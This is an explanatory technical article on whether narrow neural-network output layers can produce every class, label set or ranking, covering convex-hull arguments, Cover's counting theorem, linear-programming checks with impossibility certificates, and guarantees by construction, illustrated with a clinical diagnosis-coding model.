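# Can a neural network produce every output a task needs? Guarantees by construction and checks after training

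## What it means for a network to be able to predict an output

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a document or an image, scores each output on a fixed list, and predicts the output with the highest score. A language model picks its next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a medical coding system works with thousands of diagnosis codes. The network computes these scores from a much shorter list of intermediate numbers. Olmo 3 8B, an open language model, computes scores for 100,352 tokens from 4,096 such numbers, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026). Because there are far fewer of these numbers than scores, there can be outputs that no input will make the network predict.

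Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2024), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, found such a case in a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified patient records, and it scores 8,921 codes from only 50 numbers. One test record has seven codes, including septicemia, lymphosarcoma, influenza and a rash. Grivas (2024) lists them in a doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*. The model cannot output exactly those seven codes for any note, though it can output each of them in some other combination. Its output for this patient may be wrong by only one code, which is partly why such gaps go unnoticed. As Grivas points out, the usual accuracy measures give credit for a partly correct set, so only a count of exact matches would reveal the problem.

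### Encoder, output layer and prediction rule

The network has two parts. The encoder is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input into a feature vector, a list of d numbers. The output layer is a matrix W with n rows, one row of d weights for each class or label. It computes one score per row by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding the products. When d is smaller than n, the output layer is narrow, also called "bottlenecked" or "low-rank". The clinical model has d = 50 and n = 8,921.

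If exactly one class can be right, as with the next token, a softmax layer converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and the usual rule is to predict that class.

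If several labels can apply at once, as with diagnosis codes, a sigmoid layer converts each score s separately into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A label usually counts as present when its probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when s is positive. The prediction is then a label set, which marks each of the n labels as present (+) or absent (−). A label set is k-active if at most k labels are present.

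An output is argmaxable if at least one feature vector makes it the model's top prediction, and unargmaxable if none does. (Argmax means picking the highest-scoring item.) A softmax class is argmaxable when some feature vector gives it a strictly higher score than every other class. A label set is argmaxable when some feature vector gives a positive score to every label in the set and a negative score to every other label. Ties do not count because, as Grivas explains, a feature vector of zeros gives every class a score of zero, so allowing ties would make every class argmaxable.

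### Three labels and two features

A sigmoid layer with three labels and two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let its rows be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A feature vector (a, b) then produces the scores a, b and a + b. Three labels allow eight label sets, and six of them have a feature vector:

| Feature vector | Scores | Label set |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | +++ |
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1 | +−+ |
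| (1, −2) | 1, −2, −1 | +−− |
| (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 1 | −++ |
| (−2, 1) | −2, 1, −1 | −+− |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1, −2 | −−− |

The set ++− would need a and b to be positive and their sum negative, while −−+ would need both to be negative and their sum positive. Neither is possible, and a better encoder would not help, because the three rows themselves rule out both sets.

Each row defines a line through the origin of the feature plane, with the vectors that turn its label on to one side and those that turn it off to the other. Three different lines through one point cut the plane into six wedges. Each wedge is a region, the set of feature vectors for which the output layer predicts a given output. Grivas compares this to a pizza cut three times through its center, with one topping on one side of each cut, so that some combinations of toppings appear on no slice. Changing the weights turns the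 cuts and can change which two label sets are missing, but there are still six slices. Grivas and colleagues note that adding a constant to each score, called a bias, moves the cuts off center and creates a seventh piece, which still leaves one label set missing. In layers with thousands of labels and few features, nearly all label sets are missing.

The size of a region also matters, because the model has to produce a feature vector inside the region to make the corresponding prediction. The feature vector (2, −1) is about 0.7 from the nearest line, so any shift smaller than that leaves the prediction +−+ unchanged. This distance is one version of a margin, the amount by which features or scores can move before the prediction changes.

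### Classes that can never win

If the same three rows belong to a softmax layer, they represent three competing classes, and all three can be predicted. The vector (1, −1) gives the first class the highest score, (−1, 1) the second and (1, 1) the third. Predicting a class only requires its score to be the highest, regardless of how the others rank, while predicting a label set requires every score to have a particular sign. This is why Grivas distinguishes between "must" and "may": a narrow sigmoid layer must have unargmaxable label sets, while a narrow softmax layer may have unargmaxable classes but need not.

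A fourth class with the weights (2/3, 2/3) can never score higher than all the others. Its row is the average of the other three rows, so its score is always the average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. The fourth class can tie for the highest score, at the zero vector.

The same argument covers any class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape containing them, here a triangle with the three original rows as its corners. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For every feature vector, the score at that point is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, so at least one corner has an equal or higher score. Conversely, if a class's weight vector lies outside the hull of all the others,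 a flat boundary separates it from them, and a feature vector perpendicular to that boundary and pointing toward the class's side gives that class the highest score.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) applied this geometry to language models in *Stolen Probability*. They proved that, for any input, at least one word on the hull is at least as probable as a given word inside it. Two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the probability of a word inside the hull cannot exceed one half. In the four-class example, the maximum is one quarter. The paper illustrates the problem with the phrase "the United States of America". If the vector for "America" falls inside the hull, the model cannot give the word a high probability, even though almost nothing else could follow "the United States of".

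Demeter and colleagues set the bias aside because it was small in their models. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) includes it. A bias can make a class inside the hull predictable. If the fourth class has a bias of 1, it wins at the zero vector by 1 to 0. But a bias also makes the size of the features matter. The third class now wins only where a + b is greater than 3, and the other two also need large features. If the encoder ends in a function such as tanh, which keeps every feature strictly between −1 and 1, the fourth class always wins. The other three still have regions where they would win, but the encoder can't produce features in those regions.

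### Four questions about one output

That last case shows that an output being argmaxable does not mean the model will get it right. Argmaxable means only that some feature vector gives that output. The encoder must also be able to produce such a vector, training must find weights that make it do so, and the output must be right for the input at hand.

An output is argmaxable if some feature vector gives it, whether or not the encoder can produce that vector. Grivas's thesis explicitly assumes an ideal encoder that can produce any list of d numbers. If an output is not argmaxable, no encoder can make the network predict it, but an argmaxable output may still be out of reach for a real encoder. Finlayson and colleagues, who study complete rankings of tokens, give the same caution about their own definition, because a ranking that the output layer allows may need a feature vector that the model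 cannot produce or never happens to produce.

A network as a whole is surjective if every output has at least one input that leads to it. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask which common network designs have this property. They also point out that surjectivity doesn't guarantee a practical way to find that input.

A network that can represent every output may still fail to learn them. In principle, two features are enough for any number of classes. If the weight vectors lie at different points on a circle, each one is a corner of the hull. A feature vector that points in the same direction as a class's weight vector gives that class the highest score, and a longer one pushes its probability toward 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this for a vocabulary of any size in *Lost in Backpropagation*. They also trained a language model with 576 features on an artificial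 language in which every sequence is a single repeated symbol. The model learned small vocabularies well, but learning became harder as they raised the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols toward 131,072, until no learning rate they tried worked properly.

Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the narrow output layer, which discards most of the training signal on its way back to the encoder. The experiment alone does not establish this cause, because the amount of training data stayed fixed and a larger vocabulary therefore also meant fewer examples of each symbol, from about 40,000 with the smallest vocabulary to about 300 with the largest. It does show a model failing to learn outputs it has the capacity to express.

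Being able to predict an output is separate from accuracy, which is whether the output is right for the input. A coding model that can output the seven codes may still assign them to the wrong patient.

### Making outputs possible and making them impossible

Proving that an output is argmaxable shows that the layer can produce it, but does not limit what else the layer can produce. Constrained decoding instead guarantees that forbidden outputs never appear. At each step of text generation, a program removes every token that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a file format. This does not ensure that the model can produce every permitted output.

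The two can interact, though. Removing the third class from the four-class example without a bias leaves scores of 1, 1 and 4/3 at the feature vector (1, 1). The fourth class, which could never score highest before, now does, because removing the third class shrinks the hull. This can't happen with a sigmoid layer, where blocking one label leaves the signs of all the other scores unchanged.

The kind of guarantee needed depends on the use. A hospital wants a network that can predict every plausible set of diagnoses. Jiang and Haghtalab treat the same property as a safety problem, because if every output can be produced by some input, the harmful ones can be too. Unargmaxable outputs don't protect against this, because the trained weights determine which outputs they are and nobody has chosen them.

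### When the model samples

So far the model has always output its top prediction, but language models often draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a token inside the hull can still be drawn. In the four-class example, again with no bias and all classes allowed, the feature vector (1, 1) gives the third class a probability of about 44 percent and the first two about 16 percent each. The fourth class, which can never be the top prediction, gets about 23 percent.

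In practice, few systems sample from the whole list, because unlikely tokens tend to spoil the text. The usual remedy is truncation, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero before the draw, as Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues describe in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, and other methods drop every token below a threshold. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, which is the earlier rule of picking the top prediction.

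Whether the network can output a token therefore depends on both the layer and the decoding rule. Top-2 sampling keeps the fourth class at (1, 1), where it ranks second, but a fixed threshold above one quarter would remove it everywhere.

When a model samples its output, the way probability is divided among the leading tokens also matters, not only which token ranks first. A narrow layer cannot produce every possible distribution. But Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive bounds showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. For text generation, the narrow layer therefore seems less restrictive than the worst case suggests.

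### Checking a trained model or building in a guarantee

Needed outputs can be made argmaxable by construction, or a check after training can test whether they are. Largely the same researchers have developed both methods. A check tests whether a trained model can predict a given output. For softmax, it can cover every output, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens requires 30,000 tests. Grivas and colleagues took this approach in 2022. They concluded that most practitioners need not worry about unargmaxable tokens, and they provided tools for confirming this on one's own models. A check requires no change to the model's design or training, and it tests the weights that will actually be used.

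There are too many label sets to check each one. With 8,921 codes, the number of possible sets has 2,686 digits. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez accept that checking gives "post hoc guarantees" for particular sets, but a model that passes on every test record may still be unable to output the set that the next patient needs. They therefore argue for a guarantee by construction, which is a proof from the layer's design alone that a whole family of outputs is argmaxable. Their discrete Fourier transform (DFT) layer contains fixed columns of sines and cosines that make every k-active label set argmaxable, whatever the trained weights are.

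A simpler answer would be to add features. Grivas grants that this makes missing outputs less likely, but objects that it "sweeps the problem under the rug of high dimensions" and proves nothing about untested outputs. The objection is strongest for label sets. It does not apply to a wide layer that passes a check of the whole vocabulary, because no output is left untested. A guarantee by construction is also limited, because it covers only sets of up to k labels and somebody has to choose k. For MIMIC-III the choice was 80, since no record in the data has more codes than that, and the proof does not extend to a patient with 81.

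## How many outputs a narrow layer can produce

In the three-label example, turning the cuts changed which two label sets were missing, but there were always two. A similar rule holds for layers of any size. If the rows of W are in general position, the number of argmaxable label sets depends only on the number of labels n and the number of features d:

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

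Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Thomas Cover published this count in 1965 in a paper on pattern recognition. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended the result to any number of dimensions.

General position means that in any group of d rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. With two features, this means that no two rows lie on the same line through the origin. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the condition with probability 1. A layer that fails it has fewer argmaxable label sets than the formula gives. For example, two labels with identical rows always switch on and off together, so the layer cannot produce any label set that contains only one of them. The formula therefore gives the maximum for any layer with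 n labels, d features and no bias.

### Adding one label at a time

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) sketches a proof that builds the layer up one label at a time. Each label has a boundary where its score is zero. With two features the boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with d features it is a flat space of d−1 dimensions.

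Let R(n, d) be the number of regions that n boundaries create among d features. A new boundary runs through some of these regions and splits each of them in two, so the number of new regions equals the number of old regions it crosses. To count those, look only at the new boundary itself. The n old boundaries cut it into pieces, and each piece lies inside a different old region. Since the new boundary has d−1 dimensions, there are R(n, d−1) pieces. This gives

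R(n+1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d−1)

One label gives two regions, and so does any number of labels with a single feature, because every boundary is then the same point, zero. With two features, the first label gives 2 regions and the second and third add 2 each, for the total of six found earlier. The closed formula gives the same total, 2 × [C(2, 0) + C(2, 1)] = 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. This formula follows from the recurrence because binomial coefficients obey the same addition rule, as in Pascal's triangle. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, works through that step.

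Cover also relates the count to coin tosses. With n labels and d features, the share of the 2^n label sets that are argmaxable equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. For three labels and two features, this is the probability of at most one head in two tosses, or three quarters. Half of the label sets are argmaxable when there are half as many features as labels, and in large layers the share rises steeply around that point. With 8,921 labels, the share is about 0.1 percent at 4,310 features and about 99.9 percent at 4,610. At 50 features, it equals the probability of at most 49 heads in 8,920 tosses.

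### What training and a bias can change

The formula does not include the weights, so training cannot raise the number of argmaxable label sets above this maximum. It can move the boundaries and change which label sets are argmaxable, but each one it adds replaces another. This can still be very useful, because an application needs only some of the label sets and training tends to favor the ones in its data.

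Adding a bias raises the maximum number of argmaxable label sets exactly half as much as adding a feature would. A bias acts like an extra feature that always equals 1, whereas a real feature could also be zero or negative. In the three-label example, the maximum is six with two features, seven with two features and a bias, and all eight with three features. This is why Grivas and colleagues describe a layer with a bias as more restricted than a layer with one more feature.

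### Orders of classes under softmax

A narrow softmax layer also cannot produce many of the orders in which its classes could be ranked by score. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counts the orders that are possible. His example is an art judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of their d numerical attributes. In a softmax layer, the rows of W correspond to the paintings and the feature vector corresponds to the judge's weights.

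Four classes form six pairs. With two features and no bias, the two classes in each pair tie along a line through the origin, and crossing that line swaps their order. Six different lines through one point make 12 wedges, so the layer can produce 12 of the 24 possible orders. For more features, Cover again adds one class at a time. A new class brings n new boundaries, one for each existing class it can tie with, so the number of orders Q follows the rule

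Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d−1)

For the fourth class, this gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 orders. All orders become possible once d reaches n−1, but narrow layers cannot produce most of them. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer with two features can produce only 90. Adding a bias raises this to 916, according to Grivas and colleagues, and raises the count for four classes from 12 to 18.

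As with label sets, the total does not depend on the weights as long as they avoid special coincidences. Cover's stated condition for avoiding them is slightly too weak. For two features, it requires only that no three points lie on a line. The four corners of a square satisfy this, but opposite sides are parallel, so two pairs of tie lines coincide, leaving four distinct lines and only eight orders.

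### Why every class can survive

Cover compares two arrangements of four points, and both allow exactly 12 orders. In the first, the points are the corners of a quadrangle, and each can come first. In the second, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, like the fourth class in the earlier example, and it can never come first or last.

Of the 24 complete rankings of four classes, six put any given class first, and the class is argmaxable if the layer can produce at least one of those six. A layer can therefore be unable to produce half of all rankings and still be able to predict every class. A label set is more easily lost, because only one combination of signs produces it. Grivas calls label sets and complete rankings "atomic" outputs and single classes "compound" ones.

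The thesis also illustrates the difference with shadows. The eight label sets for three labels correspond to the corners of a cube, and going from three dimensions to two is like casting its shadow on a wall. However the cube turns, its shadow has at most six corners, and the other two fall inside the outline. Four classes correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Its shadow can be a quadrangle that keeps all four corners or a triangle with the fourth corner inside it.

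### The earlier softmax bottleneck

Machine-learning researchers first studied a different limitation of narrow output layers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) examines which probability distributions a language model can represent. For example, four probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in three independent ways, but two features can vary in only two. As Grivas shows for this case, the layer can therefore produce only the distributions on a surface within the space of all distributions.

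A layer can have this loss even when no class is unargmaxable. Suppose four classes have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that a feature vector (a, b) produces the scores a, b, −a and −b. Each weight vector is a corner of the hull, so each class can be the top prediction, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. But the first and third scores always add up to zero, and so do the second and fourth. After softmax, the first probability times the third must equal the second times the fourth. The layer cannot produce the distribution 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, because 0.7 × 0.1 is not equal to 0.1 × 0.1. It can still rank the first class highest, so this limit does not affect a system that uses only the top prediction.

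The limit on distributions matters more for some tasks than for others. In their paper on softmax, Grivas and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who found that the limit made language models worse at predicting text. The paper also cites Sainath and colleagues (2013), who used a low-rank output layer to cut a speech recognizer's parameters by 30 to 50 percent without increasing its word error rate. Neither result shows whether a model can make a given top prediction.

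### The count for 8,921 diagnosis codes

For the clinical coding model, the formula gives numbers too large to write out. The table compares them with the number of label sets within the 80-code limit.

| Label sets for 8,921 codes | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All label sets | 10^2685 |
| Label sets with at most 80 codes | 10^197 |
| Argmaxable with 50 features | at most 10^131 |
| Argmaxable with 50 features and a bias | at most 10^133 |
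| Argmaxable with 200 features | at most 10^413 |

With 50 features, the layer can produce at most about one in 10^66 of the label sets with up to 80 codes, whatever the training data, encoder or training method. The true share is even lower, because exactly half of the label sets the layer can produce assign at least 4,461 codes to a single patient, which is too many to be useful. Without a bias, reversing the sign of every feature reverses every label, so for each label set the layer can produce, it can also produce the opposite.

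In principle, a single 50-feature layer might still cover every combination that doctors actually see. Nearly all of the 10^197 label sets are arbitrary mixtures of diagnoses that no patient will ever have, and 10^131 is far more than the number of medical records that will ever exist. The count proves that a layer this narrow cannot cover all label sets of up to 80 codes, but not that the missing ones matter. The record with seven codes shows that at least one real combination was missing from the model that Grivas and colleagues trained.

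From 82 features on, the formula allows enough argmaxable label sets to cover every set of up to 80 codes, even after setting aside the useless half, so we can no longer use the count alone to show that some of these sets are unreachable. At 200 features, it allows about 10^216 times as many as needed. But having enough regions does not ensure that they match the right label sets. Grivas and colleagues found test records whose exact label sets their 200-feature model could not predict. The DFT layer needs only 2k + 1 = 161 fixed columns to guarantee all sets of up to 80 codes, because its weights give each of those sets a region.

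### Why nobody can check every label set

Testing is the only way to be sure whether an ordinary trained layer can produce a given label set, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of labels in a set. The 8,921 codes form about 40 million pairs and 118 billion triples. Grivas and colleagues took between 20 minutes and three hours to check 10,000 label sets on 50 processor threads. Even at the faster rate, checking all the pairs would take about eight weeks, and checking all the triples would take about 450 years.

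More computers would make it feasible to check all the triples, but no amount of hardware would be enough to check all label sets of up to 80 codes. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had checked a billion billion label sets per second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^116 of the 10^197 sets.

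## Checking chosen outputs after training

Nobody can test every label set, but testing one is routine. Write y_i = +1 for a label that should be present, y_i = −1 for one that should be absent, and w_i for row i of W. The score of label i is then written w_i · x. The label set is argmaxable if some feature vector x satisfies

y_i (w_i · x) > 0 for every label i

Once training has fixed the weights, these are n linear inequalities in d unknown features. Each one keeps x on the correct side of one boundary. Finding a point that satisfies them all is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

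### The largest ball in a region

A linear program maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Grivas and colleagues use one that finds the point with the most room around it. The distance from x to the boundary of label i is the size of the score divided by ‖w_i‖, the length of the row. The program looks for the largest radius r such that x lies at least r from every boundary, on the correct side:

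- maximize r
- subject to y_i (w_i · x) ≥ r ‖w_i‖ for every label i
- with every feature between −10,000 and 10,000, and r greater than 10^−8

The answer is the Chebyshev center of the region, the center of the largest ball that fits inside it. The limits on the features form a box, without which r could grow forever and the problem would have no answer, because doubling x in a layer without a bias also doubles its distance from every boundary. If the layer has a bias, the program adds it to each score.

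In the three-label example, with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the label set +−+ requires a ≥ r, −b ≥ r and a + b ≥ √2 r. If the box runs from −1 to 1, the best choice is a = 1 and b = −r, and the last condition becomes 1 − r ≥ √2 r. The largest radius is therefore 1/(1 + √2), about 0.41, at the feature vector (1, −0.41). The region for +++ is a quarter of the plane instead of an eighth, and its largest ball has radius 1. The box restricts only the ball's center, so part of the ball can lie outside the box.

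### Proving that an output is impossible

For the missing label set ++−, the conditions are a ≥ r, b ≥ r and −(a + b) ≥ √2 r. Adding them gives 0 ≥ (2 + √2) r, so r cannot be positive. The features cancel because row 1 plus row 2 minus row 3 is zero, so the first score plus the second minus the third is zero for every feature vector. This rules out ++−, where all three terms of that sum would be positive, and −−+, where all three would be negative. The multipliers (1, 1, −1) are a certificate of impossibility. Anyone can check it without trusting the software by multiplying the three rows by these numbers and confirming that the results add to zero.

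Every impossible label set has a certificate of this kind. If we reverse the sign of each row whose label should be absent, the label set is possible exactly when some feature vector makes every score positive. Such a vector exists exactly when the zero vector lies outside the convex hull of these adjusted rows. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, prove an equivalent statement. If zero is a weighted average of the rows, the same weighted average of the scores is zero for every feature vector, so the scores cannot all be positive. If zero lies outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from the hull and yields a suitable feature vector, as it did for softmax classes.

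A certificate never needs more than d + 1 rows because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a convex hull in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of the points that generate it. So when the 50-feature clinical model cannot output a set of diagnoses, one can trace the conflict to at most 51 of its 8,921 codes.

The certificate also rules out every other label set with the same signs on those 51 codes, so any label set the model can produce must have at least one of them wrong. Testing whether the model can produce a label set with only one wrong code therefore takes at most 51 more checks, rather than 8,921.

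Finding the closest possible label set, however far away it is, is much harder. The task is then to satisfy as many of the n inequalities as possible instead of all of them. Geometers call this the densest hemisphere problem, which is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set. Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, show that a discretized version is NP-complete when the number of points and the number of dimensions can both grow. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none (a belief written P ≠ NP). If the number of dimensions is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

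Approximation is also hard. For any feature vector, either it or its opposite gets at least half of the labels right, ties aside. According to *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation better than this unless P = NP.

### The same test for a softmax class

A softmax class t has to score higher than each of its rivals, so its conditions compare pairs of rows. With biases b_i, they are

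(w_i − w_t) · x + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other class i

This gives n − 1 inequalities, and the program for the largest ball is otherwise the same. In their paper on softmax, Grivas and colleagues use a smaller box, from −100 to 100.

In the earlier four-class example, the fourth class has the weights (2/3, 2/3) and the other three have the rows used above. Subtracting the fourth row from each of the others gives (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), which add up to zero. This sum is the certificate that the fourth class cannot score higher than all three others. For any input, the three score differences also add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative.

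If the fourth class has a bias of 1, each difference only has to be less than 1, and adding the three conditions gives 0 < 3, which isn't a contradiction. The region is now a triangle around the origin, and the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius of about 1.53.

### A fast search that can only prove an output possible

Grivas and colleagues found the exact program too slow to run for a whole vocabulary, so they first run a faster search called Braid Reflect. It looks for a feature vector that gives class t the highest score. Finding one such vector is enough to prove that the class can be predicted.

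The search starts from the class's own weight vector, since a feature vector that points in the same direction as a row tends to give that row a high score. If another class i wins there, the search reflects x across the boundary where t and i tie. With w = w_t − w_i and b = b_t − b_i, the new vector is

x − 2 (w · x + b) w / ‖w‖²

After the reflection, t leads i by exactly as much as it trailed before. If a third class is now ahead of both, the search reflects again.

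Suppose we want to show that the third class can win in the example with a bias. The search starts at x = (1, 1), where the third class scores 2 and the fourth scores 7/3. Reflecting x across the boundary between these two classes moves it to (2, 2), where the third class scores 4 and the fourth scores 11/3. The other two classes score 2 there, so the third class wins after one step.

If a class is unargmaxable, the search never succeeds. Without a bias, every boundary passes through the origin, so reflections preserve the length of x and the search for the fourth class moves around a circle until it reaches the step limit. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a class is unargmaxable, because the search can also miss an argmaxable class with a small region. Grivas and colleagues therefore stop after 2,500 steps and test the remaining classes with the exact program. They also use the exact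 program when the search finds a winning vector outside the box.

With this combination, a class counts as unargmaxable only after the exact program has ruled it out, so the method does not wrongly label a class unargmaxable. Demeter and colleagues used an approximate test instead. Grivas and colleagues report that nearly all the words it flagged were inside the hull, but that it found only 68 percent of such words in a comparison limited to the first 10 features of a language model.

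### How the cost grows

The linear program for one label set has n inequalities with d coefficients each, or about 446,000 coefficients for the 50-feature clinical model. Checking a label set takes between 6 and 54 seconds of processor time, calculated from the times Grivas and colleagues report, and takes longer for layers with more features. Linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, so a single check remains feasible as n and d grow. The total time rises in proportion to the number of outputs checked, although the checks can run in parallel.

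For softmax, a larger vocabulary increases the size of each program and the number of programs. Grivas and colleagues describe the exact method as slow above about 1,000 classes. The Olmo model described earlier has 100,352 tokens and 4,096 features, so each program would have about 411 million coefficients, and a full check would require one program per token.

The reflection search makes such a check more practical. Each step only computes the scores for one feature vector, as the output layer does whenever the model generates a token. Because the starting points are the rows of W, the first step for all classes is equivalent to multiplying W by its own transpose. For Olmo, that takes about 41 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The number of further steps depends on the model. For the language models that Grivas and colleagues checked, the search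 took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, but for some translation models it took thousands of steps for some tokens. Their scan of 150 models took three days on a 12-core desktop processor.

### Solver precision and the size of the box

In theory, an output is argmaxable however small its region is. But a solver works with rounded numbers and accepts an inequality that is off by a small tolerance, so it can find a region for an impossible output. The lowest tolerance in Gurobi, the solver that Grivas and colleagues used, is 10^−9. If each of the three conditions for ++− may be off by that much, adding them allows a radius of up to about 0.9 × 10^−9, though the true region is empty. Requiring r to exceed 10^−8 excludes such false regions.

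That threshold is not safe for every layer, because the false radius can be as large as the tolerance divided by the length of the shortest row. A row shorter than 0.1 could therefore raise it above 10^−8. Rescaling the rows to length 1 before the check removes this problem without moving any boundary. Multiplying W by the feature vector that the solver returns provides another check. If every entry of the product has the required sign and is larger in absolute value than the rounding error of the multiplication, the output is argmaxable, whatever tolerance the solver used.

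Errors in the other direction, where the check fails to confirm an argmaxable output, are harder to catch. Grivas and colleagues checked DFT layers on BioASQ, a task in which a model assigns subject headings to biomedical abstracts. In the median run with 25 trainable columns, the program could not confirm that 5 of 10,000 test label sets were argmaxable, although a proof guarantees that all of them are. The solver reported one of these sets as infeasible and stopped on the others with "unrecoverable numerical difficulties". Their regions are probably too small for the solver to detect.

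An "infeasible" result therefore means that the solver found no ball larger than the threshold inside this box. The 2022 softmax paper takes this to mean that the class is unargmaxable, while Grivas's thesis concludes only that no region of detectable size exists. Proving impossibility requires a certificate whose multipliers make the rows cancel exactly, preferably confirmed in exact arithmetic. If the rows cancel only with the help of the limits on the features, the certificate doesn't prove that the region is empty, because the region could be too small or too far away to detect.

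A region's radius also depends on the size of the box. For a layer without a bias, making the box 100 times larger makes every radius 100 times larger. Grivas chose the larger box for label sets because it brings smaller regions above the solver's threshold. In a box that extends to 10,000, a radius of 1 is one ten-thousandth of the distance from the center to a side. The same region would have a radius of 0.01 in the box used for softmax. Comparing two layers requires dividing each radius by the size of its box, and even then the result indicates little about noise unless the encoder's features fill the box.

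A bias complicates the comparison because some regions grow with the box and others do not. In the four-class example with a bias, the first three classes each have a largest radius of 100 in a box that extends to 100, and 10,000 in a box that extends to 10,000. The fourth class has a radius of 1.53 in both. In a box that extends only to 1, only the fourth class passes the check. Because the choice of box can change which classes pass, the box should match the features that the encoder produces.

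Grivas and colleagues tested their limit of 100 on two translation models in which they had found unargmaxable tokens. They ran 10 million sentence pairs through each model and recorded the features that reached the output layer. The features stayed between about −57 and 59 in the Bulgarian–English model and between about −95 and 94 in the English–Russian model. Both ranges fit inside the box, though the second comes close to its edge. The limit is therefore reasonable for those models, but the test does not rule out that another sentence would exceed it.

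### What a checked sample supports

Checking test records shows whether the model can output each label set in the sample. It can also help estimate the failure rate for future records, if they come from the same source. Suppose the model cannot output the label sets of a share p of all records. The probability that 10,000 independent records include none of these is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03 percent. If a check of 10,000 records finds no failures, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. For the 3,371 records in the clinical test set, the limit is about 0.09 percent.

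Such a limit is weaker than a guarantee, but it may be enough for many uses. A hospital that codes 100,000 records a year could expect at most about 30 whose exact codes the network cannot produce. The limit does not identify these records. They could all involve the same rare combination of diseases, and a combination that occurs once in a million records will probably not appear in the sample.

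The calculation also depends on how the sample was drawn. Several records from one patient are not independent. Training records are a poor choice because training has already pushed the layer toward making those label sets possible. A test set also loses some of its value if somebody has used it to choose the number of features. The bound does not carry over to another hospital or to the first months of an epidemic, when different diagnoses occur together. It also applies only to the weights that were checked, so a retrained model needs a new check.

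To lower the limit to one in a million, about 3 million records would have to pass. At the speeds that Grivas and colleagues report, checking them would take between four days and five and a half weeks on 50 processor threads. Collecting that many correctly coded records would probably be harder.

### One condition for all sets of up to k labels

Certificates also lead to an exact test for a whole family of label sets. A certificate's multipliers can be written as a list m, with one entry per label and zeros for the rows it does not use. The rows, each multiplied by its entry in m, add up to zero. In matrix notation this is W^T m = 0, and m is called a null vector. The null vector rules out a label set if all of the vector's positive entries belong to labels that should be present and all of its negative entries belong to labels that should be absent.

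For a layer without a bias, this gives the following criterion: all k-active label sets are argmaxable exactly when every nonzero null vector has at least k + 1 positive entries. The proof has two short parts:

- If some null vector has k or fewer positive entries, mark exactly those labels as present and all others as absent. The result is a k-active label set, and the null vector is a certificate against it.
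- If some k-active label set is impossible, it has a certificate. The positive entries of that certificate all belong to labels that are present, so there are at most k of them.

Reversing every sign in a null vector gives another null vector, so each one must also have at least k + 1 negative entries.

In the three-label example, every null vector is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). One such multiple, (−1, −1, 1), has a single positive entry, so the criterion fails even for k = 1. This vector rules out the label set −−+, one of the two that were missing.

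A layer with four labels and three features can do better if its rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The first row plus the third equals the second plus the fourth, so the null vectors are the multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1). The only sets that are not argmaxable are therefore the two that match the signs of these vectors, +−+− and −+−+. Each contains two labels, so every set with at most one label is argmaxable.

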